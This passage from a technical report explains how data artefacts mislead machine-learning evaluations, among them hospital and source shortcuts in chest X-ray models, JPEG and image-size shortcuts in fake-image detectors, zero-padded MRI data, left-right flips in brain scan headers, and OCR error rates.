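A real model would probably also learn something about the disease. Suppose the images show a genuine sign that is present in 75% of cases and 25% of non-cases. If the sign and the hospital are independent within each group, the best way to combine them in the original collection is to add their log odds:

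hospital: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

sign: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

An image from A without the sign scores 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10, which is above zero, so the model labels it positive. The hospital determines the model's prediction whenever the two clues disagree. The model's AUC is 0.945 in the original collection and 0.625 at the clinic, whereas a model that used only the sign would have an AUC of 0.75 in both. A developer who compared the two models on held-out images from the original collection would choose the one that performs worse at the clinic.

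### Pneumonia at three American hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real collection with similar proportions. It included 112,120 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the combined NIH and Mount Sinai set, and 20% of the others.

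The researchers trained the same kind of network on each of these two hospitals separately and on both together. The AUCs on images kept out of training were:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

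The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set, but 0.733 and 0.805 within the individual hospitals, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. The AUC is calculated from pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In about three quarters of the mixed set's pairs, the two images came from different hospitals. A network can rank most of these pairs correctly by identifying the hospital, without detecting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the images by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

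Combining the hospitals did not visibly harm the network's performance elsewhere. Its 0.815 in Indiana was the best of the three results there, although this figure is imprecise because the Indiana images included only 39 cases. The problem was that the 0.931 estimate would have led a buyer to expect too much.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right were an especially strong clue, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in acquisition, processing and compression may explain this.

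The same problem can occur inside one hospital. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The researchers learned afterwards that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images were archived with light and dark reversed. They noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images.

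### Changing only the link between hospital and disease

To test whether a network that can recognise a hospital also uses that information to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

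| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on new images from the same hospitals. Their performance on images from Indiana did not improve. Because the researchers deliberately changed only the link between hospital and label, this is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

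It is less certain that the unbalanced training made the networks worse in Indiana, despite the lower scores in the last column. Indiana had so few cases that the 95% confidence intervals for the lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced group (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

### COVID-19 images from journals and websites

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. The source then predicted the label perfectly, so no test on that collection could show whether a model had learned to recognize the disease or the source.

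DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a collection of this kind. The positive images were 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negative images were the same NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues had used. Models trained on this collection did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. (This probably refers to the part of the AUC above 0.5, the level of guessing.)

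The researchers had expected the Spanish images to be a safer training set because the positive and negative images came from the same region. But models trained on them also did well on held-out images from that set and poorly on the other collection. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the gap. One was the size of the network, but simpler models had the same gap. The other was that images in journals might show more obvious disease than those of ordinary patients with a positive laboratory test, but the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

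Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes the work as an audit of hundreds of models. DeGrave and colleagues trained their own versions of these models from published descriptions, because developers seldom released the finished ones.

### Finding the parts of the image that mattered

DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to find out what their models had learned. They began with saliency maps, which give each pixel i of an X-ray x an importance

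φ_i(x) = E[(x_i − x'_i) × ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i].

Here x' is a reference X-ray without COVID-19, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how x' and x are blended. The derivative measures how much a small change in the pixel would change the model's output f. E is the average over many references and blends.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Others highlighted the left and right markers, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm. The map for one positive image highlighted only the diaphragm.

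Next, the researchers trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, and vice versa. It changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also often added or removed markers and changed the edges of the image. The original models usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the alterations included features the models relied on.

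Both methods show what a model responds to, but they do not isolate one feature. The researchers therefore edited some images by hand. They swapped the markers of one positive and one negative X-ray, which divided the model's odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by about 280 and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only about four raised the negative image's score as much.

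Moving a negative image's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied its predicted odds of being positive by about 700. These figures are for individual images, so they show that the markers and shoulders can affect the prediction, but not how much they do so on average.

Testing a model at an outside hospital does not always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from the other collection. If men have COVID-19 more often than women in both collections, a model can use sex instead of signs of disease and still pass the outside test.

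These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his computer science department at the University of Washington, that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether anyone used it for patient care.

Careful collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small models that each detect one kind of shortcut. These models could use sharpness and contrast to separate the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a collection made by computer scientists. They detected no such differences in three collections assembled by medical professionals, though those collections may still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or the position of the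 patient.

### Real photographs as JPEGs, generated ones as PNGs

Programs that detect AI-generated pictures are especially prone to shortcuts. A good fake looks like a photograph, so a detector has to rely on faint traces in the pixels, and file compression leaves similar traces.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six collections used to train fake-image detectors. In all six, all or most of the real photographs had been saved as JPEGs, while the generated images were PNGs. PNG, unlike JPEG, keeps every pixel exactly. The photographs in one collection had been converted to PNG, but conversion does not remove the traces of JPEG compression.

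The researchers tested detectors trained on GenImage, a large collection that combines ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. When they compressed the generated test images as JPEGs, even at the high quality setting of 95, the detectors classified many more of them as real. This result alone does not prove that the detectors had learned to recognise JPEGs, because compression may also have destroyed the traces left by the generators.

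They therefore compressed real photographs, which contain no such traces. They used uncompressed portraits and a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney:

| Format of the real portraits | Correctly classified as real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.0% |

The detector labelled about one in five of the uncompressed portraits fake and none of the heavily compressed ones. Compression removes detail, so it should not make a photograph easier to recognise as real. The detector had evidently learned to treat JPEG traces as a sign of authenticity.

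Image size was another shortcut. Each generator in GenImage produces square images of a single size, which ranges from 128 to 1,024 pixels per side depending on the generator, while most of the photographs measure around 450 pixels on each side. The detector resizes every image to 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on the amount of resizing. Detectors often made more mistakes on photographs that were close in size to the fakes they were trained on.

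### After matching compression and size

Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors only on photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and generated images compressed to the same quality. On test images compressed to quality 95, the new detectors averaged 67.17% accuracy across the generators, compared with 53.91% for the old ones. At quality 60, they averaged 55.07%, compared with 50.58%. Guessing would give about 50%, so matching the compression helped but did not make the detectors good at recognising heavily compressed fakes.

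For the next version, they also matched the size. They kept only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side, used generators that produce 512-pixel images, and balanced the subjects of the real and generated pictures. The training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across all the generators improved:

| Type of network | Original training images | Matched training images |
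|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.68% | 82.74% |
| Swin-T | 74.09% | 85.83% |

Matching the compression alone improved this average only marginally. The version that also matched the size improved it more, but that version changed the subjects and cropping too, so the larger gain can't be attributed to size alone.

Matching the training images made one result worse, as the shortcut explanation would predict. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images had been very good at recognising images from Wukong, another generator with the same picture size. Their accuracy on Wukong fell by about 7 points, apparently because part of the earlier success had come from the size.

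### Do newer detectors still depend on the format?

Some do. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, examined six detectors published between 2023 and 2025, each of which gives an image a probability of being fake. They compressed real and generated images at several quality levels and recorded how the probabilities changed. For a quality level l, let R_l be the average change for real images and F_l the average change for fakes. The bias score is the average of

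|R_l + F_l|

over all the levels, and it can range from 0 to 2. If compression only hides the traces of the generator, the detector becomes less sure about both groups. The probability falls for fakes and rises for real images by a similar amount, so the sum stays near zero. If JPEG traces count as evidence of a real photograph, both probabilities fall and the sum is large.

To check the measure, Ricker and colleagues built a detector with the fault on purpose. They trained it on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes, and it had a bias score of 1.059. A similar detector that saw both groups at varying quality levels scored 0.053. The six published detectors had the following results:

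| Detector | Average change, real images | Average change, fakes | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |
| SPAI | +0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| DRCT | +0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| UnivFD | +0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |

AIDE, from 2025, was about as biased as the deliberately flawed detector. Its developers had trained it on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion images, a combination also found in GenImage, so the JPEG shortcut is a plausible cause. Ricker and colleagues suggest another possibility, that AIDE relies on fine detail, which JPEG compression weakens.

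The usual measures, accuracy and AUC, would not have revealed AIDE's problem, because both rose on average for these images after compression. AIDE's average fake probability for the real photographs fell by 0.547, so it must have been at least that high before compression. Compression corrected many of these false alarms, but it also led AIDE to rate fakes as more likely to be real.

Of the six detectors, B-Free was the least biased by JPEG compression. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes how B-Free's developers designed its training and tests to avoid such differences, making the fakes from the real photographs so that the two groups had similar content. But B-Free was more sensitive to JPEG on another set of images, and rotation affected all six detectors. Several detectors also reacted more strongly to WebP, a newer compressed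 format, than to JPEG.

*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) offers a counterexample. In the main experiments, the real images were again JPEGs and the fakes PNGs. The researchers then retrained their detector on PNGs only, and it performed consistently well on PNGs and on JPEGs of two quality levels. The method can therefore work without using file format as a shortcut, but the detector trained on mixed formats may still have relied on it, since this test covered only the retrained version.

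Using the same format for every image isn't enough either. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined a collection in which both the real and the generated images were JPEGs. A JPEG file contains a table that specifies how coarsely to round each wave pattern. In the files the researchers checked, all the real images had one table and all the generated images had another, so a program could separate them without decoding the pixels. The detectors in the study did much worse on a set of screenshots, perhaps because they had relied on compression traces, or perhaps because they couldn't handle unfamiliar images. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) avoids the problem of differing tables by saving every image with the same program and table.

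A mismatch in how test images were saved can distort results even when the detector has never trained on them. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors that need no training on examples of real and fake images. On the original GenImage files, strong compression appeared to raise one detector's AUC by 0.022. When the researchers first saved all the images as JPEGs of the same quality, the gain halved to 0.011, and nearly all of what remained came from one generator. The mismatch had therefore exaggerated the gain from compression, but it had not changed the detectors' strengths and weaknesses on the different generators.

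### When the source is useful information

An X-ray's source can also carry real information about risk. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of the portable X-rays from the wards had a pneumonia label, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The odds were about 1.4 times as high on the wards, so there is some reason for a model to raise its estimate when it recognises a ward X-ray. DeGrave told the Allen School that a similar shortcut, inferring a patient's age from an X-ray, "is not wrong per se", but that a doctor would not expect it and could not see it.

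Knowing where an X-ray came from helps predict disease only while the link between source and disease holds at the place of use. In the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images, coming from Mount Sinai multiplied the odds of a pneumonia label by about 43. That figure is specific to this mixture of hospitals and does not apply in Indiana. It also partly reflects labelling differences rather than risk, because the labelling program for Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the NIH labels were stricter.

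Within one hospital, the link between X-ray machine and disease risk may last longer, but a change of equipment can break it. If Mount Sinai moved its ward machines to the emergency department, a model that had learned to recognise them would assign emergency patients the risk level of ward patients.

The model's score can also mislead a doctor who has already counted the same information. A doctor who knows that a patient is on a ward may already have raised the odds of pneumonia by a factor of 1.4. If the score includes the same factor and the doctor treats the score as independent evidence from the image, the odds rise by a factor of about 2 instead of 1.4.

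Some clues appear only after the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung and which are often visible in X-rays labeled with that condition. A model that relies on the tube could do well on old images from every hospital but miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who have not yet been treated.

A model can perform better at other hospitals if it ignores some information that is related to the diagnosis. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek, Lee and another colleague had earlier trained a pneumonia model to disregard whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. The direction is related to risk because beams from the front are more common for patients who are too ill to stand. They reported that the model still predicted pneumonia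 better at outside hospitals than a standard model did.

File format is weak evidence of whether an image is fake. Cameras and phones usually save JPEGs and many generators save PNGs, so a PNG with no history of compression may deserve a closer look. But social networks often compress uploaded images, and anyone who wants to pass off a fake as a photograph can save it as a JPEG in a few seconds.

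## Public MRI archives: processed images used as raw data, and brains stored left for right

When researchers use processed images from public MRI archives as raw data, traces of the processing make the task easier than it would be on a real scanner, so test results look too good. Some archives have also stored brains with left and right reversed, which is easy to miss because the two halves look so similar.

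### From radio signals to an image

An MRI scanner records faint radio signals from protons in the body, rather than pixels. The protons emit these signals after the scanner places the patient in a strong magnetic field and sends a short radio pulse. The frequency of the signal is proportional to the strength of the field (Block, 2022, *Subtle pitfalls in the search for faster medical imaging*). The scanner adds a second field that grows stronger from one side of the body to the other, so each position has its own frequency.

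The scanner varies this second field to measure how much of each spatial frequency the body contains. A spatial frequency is a broad or fine wave pattern of light and dark. Researchers call the full set of measurements k-space. The broad waves at its centre carry the overall shapes, and the fine waves at its edges carry the detail. Software adds the waves together with a Fourier transform to produce the image.

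The scanner needs time to work through k-space, and switching the fields faster could stimulate the patient's nerves. Skipping some of the measurements shortens the scan, but then software has to make up for the gaps. It typically looks for the image x that minimises

½‖Ex − y‖² + λR(x).

Here y is the measured data, and E converts an image x into the measurements the scanner would have made of it. The first term is small when the image fits the data. R(x) is large for implausible images, and λ sets how much plausibility counts. Older methods base R on a simple rule, such as that images consist of fairly uniform areas. A reconstruction model learns from examples what a plausible image looks like.

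To train and test such a model, developers take complete k-space data, hide part of them and compare the model's reconstruction with the complete image. But few archives offer raw k-space data, partly because the data can contain confidential patient information. Many more offer finished images. Some developers download these images and run the Fourier transform in reverse to produce data that look like raw k-space.

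### Why zero-padding makes the task easier

In *Implicit data crimes* (2022), Shimron, Tamir and colleagues studied zero-padding and JPEG compression, two processing steps that can distort such experiments. The title alludes to "inverse crime", an older term for testing a method on simulated data that share the method's simplifications.

Many commercial scanners enlarge the image by surrounding the measured k-space with zeros before the Fourier transform. The image then has more pixels but no more information.

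Suppose a scanner measures eight waves along a row of tissue, and zero-padding adds eight finer ones, each with an amount of 0. To simulate a scan that takes half the time, a developer keeps eight of the 16 waves, namely the coarsest four and every third wave after that.

| Wave, from coarse to fine | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
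| Original data | kept | kept | – | – | kept | – | – | kept | do not exist |
| Padded data | kept | kept | kept | kept | – | – | kept | – | 10, 13 and 16 kept |

If the software simply sets every missing wave to 0, the relative error is the square root of the missing squares divided by all the squares:

original: √((4² + 3² + 2² + 1²) / 171) = 0.42

padded: √((2² + 2² + 1²) / 171) = 0.23

Padding lowers the error by 45%, although the tissue and the method are the same. The developer reports using half of the data in both cases, but with padding the simulated scan includes five of the eight real measurements instead of four. The padding values that the scan leaves out add no error, because their correct value is 0.

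Sampling patterns in MRI research often favour the centre of k-space. Shimron and colleagues created patterns that kept 17% of all points, which corresponds to a scan six times as fast. With twofold zero-padding, the same patterns kept 24% or 38% of the real measurements, depending on how strongly they favoured the centre, so the scan was only 4.1 or 2.6 times as fast.

In a real archive, the padding is less obvious than in this example. Scanners combine the signals from several receiver coils by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This leaves small artificial values where the zeros were, so the k-space that a developer calculates from the image looks fully measured.

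### How much the results improved artificially

To measure the effect, Shimron and colleagues took raw knee scans from fastMRI, a public archive of genuine k-space data, and processed copies of them in controlled steps. They tuned, trained and tested three methods separately on each copy. Compressed sensing assumes that a few simple patterns are enough to describe an image. Dictionary learning builds the image from small patches that it learns from the scan itself. The third method, MoDL, uses a neural network. The simulated scans kept a quarter of the points, and the error is the normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE):

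| Method | Preference for the centre | Error, no padding | Error, twofold padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | weak | 0.0131 | 0.0098 | −26% |
| Dictionary learning | weak | 0.0167 | 0.0106 | −37% |
| Neural network | weak | 0.0131 | 0.0081 | −38% |
| Compressed sensing | strong | 0.0119 | 0.0079 | −34% |
| Dictionary learning | strong | 0.0138 | 0.0080 | −42% |
| Neural network | strong | 0.0114 | 0.0068 | −41% |

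Shimron and colleagues' results suggest that padding can change which method looks best, even when every method uses the same processed images. When sampling only weakly favoured the centre, compressed sensing and the neural network had the same error on unpadded data, but the network's error was 17% lower on padded data. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, compressed sensing scored higher than the network without padding (0.91 to 0.89) and lower with it (0.93 to 0.95). These results are a stronger objection to the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that using the same processed images for every method keeps the comparison fair than the one Shimron and colleagues give. They say such comparisons are only sometimes useful, because papers also compare absolute figures such as how much faster a scan becomes.

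JPEG compression lowers the error for a different reason, which is that it removes weak patterns from the image and leaves less detail to reconstruct. The reference image lacks the same detail, so the error measure does not include the loss. At the strongest compression in the study, the error fell by 36–44% for the network and by 39–67% for compressed sensing. (The largest artificial improvement in the abstract is 48%, but the table of results includes the 67% figure.) Even at the default JPEG setting, the error for one example image was 30% lower, although the reconstruction looked much the same.

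The researchers also gave unpadded scans to a network they had trained on padded ones. It performed up to 47% worse than it did on padded versions of the same scans. The images were blurrier, and some fine details near the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, were barely visible.

The training data may not account for the whole drop, because unpadded scans are harder for any network. In the table, a network trained and tested on unpadded data also has a much larger error than one trained and tested on padded data. The 47% therefore measures how much a test on padded images can overstate performance, but not how much training on raw data would have helped. The test images for these statistics came from only seven people, and the researchers had reduced the scans to a single coil and discarded a part of the signal that finished images also lack.

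It is unclear how many published results have this problem. Shimron and colleagues found signs of zero-padding in two public archives and write that, when reviewing papers, they increasingly saw processed data used as raw data, but they did not count cases. They also mention that 73.3% of websites contain JPEG files, which is weak evidence about medical archives. Shimron told the Cockrell School of Engineering at the University of Texas that the mistake is easy to make because curators do not always describe how they processed the data.

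### "Fully sampled" data with calculated values

Even an archive of k-space data can contain values that no scanner measured. Most clinical scanners have several receiver coils, each picking up some parts of the body more strongly than others. Parallel imaging uses these differences to calculate values that the scanner did not measure.

Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, warn that archives can present k-space data as fully sampled when some points were calculated rather than measured. In their example from a popular public data set, stripes in k-space reveal the calculated points.

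Suppose the scanner measured the values 10 and 6 but skipped the one between them, and the software filled in 8. If a developer later hides the 8 to test a model, and the model also calculates 8, the test will show no error even though the true value was 9.

For methods that calculate each missing value as a weighted sum, Frenklak and colleagues express the error in such a test as the original measurements multiplied by

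ΔW = W(P, T) W(T, A) − W(P, A).

P is the set of points the scanner measured, T is the set the test keeps, and A is the set of all points. W(P, T) contains the weights for calculating the values at T from those at P. If the test keeps exactly the points the scanner measured, W(P, T) changes nothing, so the two terms cancel and the reported error is zero.

The effect was smaller in less extreme cases. In a simulation of a 32 × 32 object where the scanner measured every second line and the test kept every third, the upper limit on the error fell only slightly. The theory does not yet cover neural networks, but the researchers had reported in earlier experiments that methods evaluated on completed data do worse on data from a scan that was actually shortened.

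Radiologists could notice missing detail that barely affects the usual measures, but few studies include their assessments. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both a numerical quality measure and a human assessment of the same data. The true number may be higher because the count was based on titles, abstracts and index terms. They also calculated that erasing a small stroke lesion of 100 mm³ would change the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common quality measure, by only about 0.03 decibels. By comparison, a 41% fall in error, like the network's on padded knee scans, raises PSNR by about 4.6 decibels if the peak brightness stays the same, so an artificial improvement can easily outweigh the loss of a lesion.

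### Simulated data that worked on real scans

Simulated k-space can still be useful for training if it imitates real measurements closely enough. Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, generated 1.1 million training examples from ordinary photographs. Their software simulated a new arrangement of receiver coils for each example, added realistic noise at many levels, and used the same pattern of skipped measurements as the later tests.

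They then tested on real k-space data from 14 collections. One of these, the fastMRI brain scans, had been used to train the competing supervised models. On the unfamiliar collections in the main comparison, a model trained only on simulated data outperformed all the competing methods. It also did much better there than a model of the same design trained on the fastMRI brain scans, so the advantage did not come from the new design alone. However, the tests removed measurements from complete scans instead of using scans that were actually faster.

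Shang and colleagues' work differs from the padded knee scans mainly in its simulation and test data. They modelled the coils and noise that a finished image no longer contains, and they tested the results on real measurements. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), a review co-written by Shimron, also recommends testing on real raw data after any training on synthetic data. If raw data have only been zero-padded, developers can crop k-space to its original size, but cropping does not restore what a scanner discards when it combines the coils.

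### How a file records left and right

An image can also have correct pixel values but incorrect metadata about their position. Brain researchers usually convert scans from DICOM, the hospital format, to a research format called NIfTI. A NIfTI file stores the scan as a three-dimensional grid of numbers, and its header contains the rule for converting a position in the grid into a position in the body. In one header that OpenfMRI's *Updated Orientation Information in NIfTI Headers* reproduces, the rule for the left-right direction is

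x = −3.125 i + 97.93,

where i is the column number and x is in millimetres. NIfTI defines x as increasing towards the patient's right. Column 10 is therefore at 66.7 mm, on the right, and column 50 is at −58.3 mm, on the left. If a program loses the minus sign or assumes the opposite column order, it swaps the two sides. The picture still looks like a normal brain.

After users reported problems, OpenfMRI, a public archive of brain scans, published a notice listing 13 affected data sets. Every orientation field in the faulty files contained a zero, probably because researchers had used older conversion software. When OpenfMRI aligned such a file with a standard brain, a structure from the person's left hemisphere ended up in the right one.

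The archive could repair some files by converting the original DICOM scans again. Where these no longer existed, it often assigned an approximate orientation based on the usual scanning procedure. In one data set, on a gambling task, the Balloon Analog Risk-taking Task, it fully corrected the scans of seven people and approximately corrected those of seven others. It did not correct several other data sets, but warned users to be careful with them.

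Conversion can go wrong in other ways. *Beware (Surprisingly Common) Left-Right Flips in Your MRI Data* (Glen, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes Siemens files that stack slices in reverse order and record this only in a non-standard part of the header. An operator can also enter the patient's position incorrectly. An older research format, Analyze 7.5, has no reliable orientation information, and a NIfTI header can contain two contradictory rules. Some programs ignore the header altogether.

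A uniform collection can still contain errors made before its scans were standardized. The release notes of the 1000 Functional Connectomes Project, which combines brain scans from many contributors, say that its curators converted the functional scans to NIfTI and gave them all the same orientation. If a contributor's file already had the wrong side marked as left, this step would not have corrected it.

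### Finding a flip with two scans of one person

Studies of brain activity usually collect a detailed anatomical scan and a series of coarser functional scans in one session. Glen and colleagues detect left-right flips with a program that aligns the two kinds of scan, then mirrors one and aligns them again. Human brains are slightly asymmetrical, so the folds match better when both scans have the same orientation. If the mirrored version fits better, one of the headers is probably wrong.

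The fluid around the brain is dark in the usual anatomical scan and bright in the functional one, so the program cannot compare brightness directly. Instead, it divides the images into small regions and looks for places where one scan is dark and the other bright.

With this method, Glen and colleagues found systematic flips in all three large public collections they examined: the 1000 Functional Connectomes Project, OpenfMRI and ABIDE, a collection for autism research. The organisers confirmed and corrected the errors. The paper does not give the share of scans affected.

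In a later test on 178 people from public collections, the researchers mirrored the anatomical scans of 90. The program classified all 178 correctly. It was less reliable on macaques, whose brains are more symmetrical. An earlier processing step failed for seven of the 26 macaques, and the program classified 17 of the other 19 correctly, often by a narrow margin.

The comparison misses an error that both scans share, and when the scans disagree, it does not show which one is wrong. For this reason, *Quality control practices in FMRI analysis* recommends excluding a participant whose scans appeared to have opposite orientations. The documentation of FSL, a widely used software package for brain images, warns that people who correct an orientation by hand can easily confuse left and right unless they can see a marker or a known asymmetry. Taping a vitamin E capsule, which is visible in the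 scan, to a recorded side of the head would identify left and right, but Glen and colleagues write that few researchers do this.

Direction errors can also occur during later processing. In the Human Connectome Project's *HCP-YA Data Release Updates Known Issues and Planned fixes*, the curators report that they processed some functional scans of 25 people with the wrong encoding direction. Software needs this direction to correct distortions, so the results were wrong even though nobody had swapped left and right.

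### A mirrored reference atlas

An error in a reference file can spread to every study that uses it. Rohlfing (2013), in *Incorrect ICBM-DTI-81 atlas orientation and white matter labels*, examined a popular atlas of the brain's nerve-fibre tracts. Researchers align their own scans with this atlas to identify the tract at each point. The version he downloaded in 2010 was a mirror image of two other standard brains because its header lacked a minus sign, although the pixels were in the same order in all the files. Fifteen regions also had entirely wrong names.

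By 2012, the distributors had changed the atlas without announcing it. They swapped the left and right region names to match the faulty coordinates but did not reorient the image. If someone later repaired the header, every left or right label would be on the wrong side.

The shape of the brains suggests that the atlas was the mirrored one, though Rohlfing could not prove this without the original participants' scans. In right-handed people, the back of the left hemisphere usually protrudes further than the right, as it did in the other two standard brains but not in the atlas.

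Later researchers have taken precautions. *Age-Related Variations in Regional White Matter Volumetry and Microstructure*, a study of 1,713 students, used a version of the atlas without these faults and averaged most regions across the two hemispheres, so a simple left-right swap would have been harmless in those regions. *Impact of Chatbot-Based Cognitive Training on Cognitive Function and White Matter Integrity*, a clinical trial, describes a separate check of left and right before the analysis.

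### Effects on findings and on trained models

The flips are well documented, but their effect on published findings is mostly inferred. Rohlfing expects a mirrored atlas to make alignment only slightly less accurate, because the hemispheres are similar. He thinks the consequences are serious for studies that compare the two sides, and that wrong region names are a problem for any study that used them. He does not identify a published result that was wrong for this reason.

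A simple calculation shows what could happen to a comparison of left and right. If the true average difference is d and a share q of the scans is flipped, the measured difference is

(1 − q)d − qd = (1 − 2q)d.

If 10% of the scans are flipped, the study finds 80% of the true difference. If half are flipped, it finds none, and if all are flipped, it finds the full difference on the wrong side. Glen and colleagues note that scans from the same acquisition and conversion process usually share the same error. A study from one site could therefore report a reversed result, while a study that combines several sites might only find a smaller difference.

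Neither Glen and colleagues nor Rohlfing measured the effect on trained models, which probably depends on the task. A flip may barely change a model's estimate of total brain volume. If the flipped scans came mostly from a site that supplied most of the patients, a model could use the orientation as a shortcut, as the pneumonia networks used the hospital. A model that outlines a tumour might trace it perfectly in the image, but if the header is wrong, the software would still report the tumour in the wrong hemisphere.

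## Old print and scanned numbers: recognition errors that entered archives

People who use digitised books or newspapers often work only with the text that software extracted from them. A misread letter can therefore enter a search index, a word count or a language model's training data unnoticed. Such errors can arise when the print differs from the type the software was trained on, or when a scanner changes the image before text recognition begins.

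### From a page image to text

OCR starts with a picture of the page, which layout analysis separates into blocks of text, puts in reading order and divides into lines. Mistakes at this stage can join unrelated words. The meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy", for example, came from software that read straight across two columns. Vertical writing is also difficult. *CHURRO* (2025), a paper on a model for historical documents, reports that a model without special training often failed to recognise that East Asian pages ran from top to bottom.

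The recognition step then turns each line into characters. Older programs split the line into single characters and classified each by hand-designed features of its shape. Newer ones usually pass the whole line to a neural network trained on transcribed examples. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, point out that errors carry over from one stage to the next. For example, a line that layout analysis misses never reaches recognition.

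Many recognition programs finish by correcting the text with a dictionary or language model. This step can change a misread "tbe" to "the", but it can also turn a rare surname into a common word.

Vision-language models combine these steps. They generate the text token by token from the page image and learned patterns of which words usually follow each other. The language-based correction is part of the recognition, so a user can't simply switch it off.

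### How 2% of characters becomes 10% of words

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate (CER),

CER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of characters that the software substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of characters in the correct text. If it reads "best" as "beft", the CER for that word is 1/4, or 25%. The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula with whole words, so here it is 100%.

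A CER of 2% sounds low, but one wrong character is enough to spoil a word. If errors fall independently, the chance that a word of n letters contains at least one is

1 − 0.98^n.

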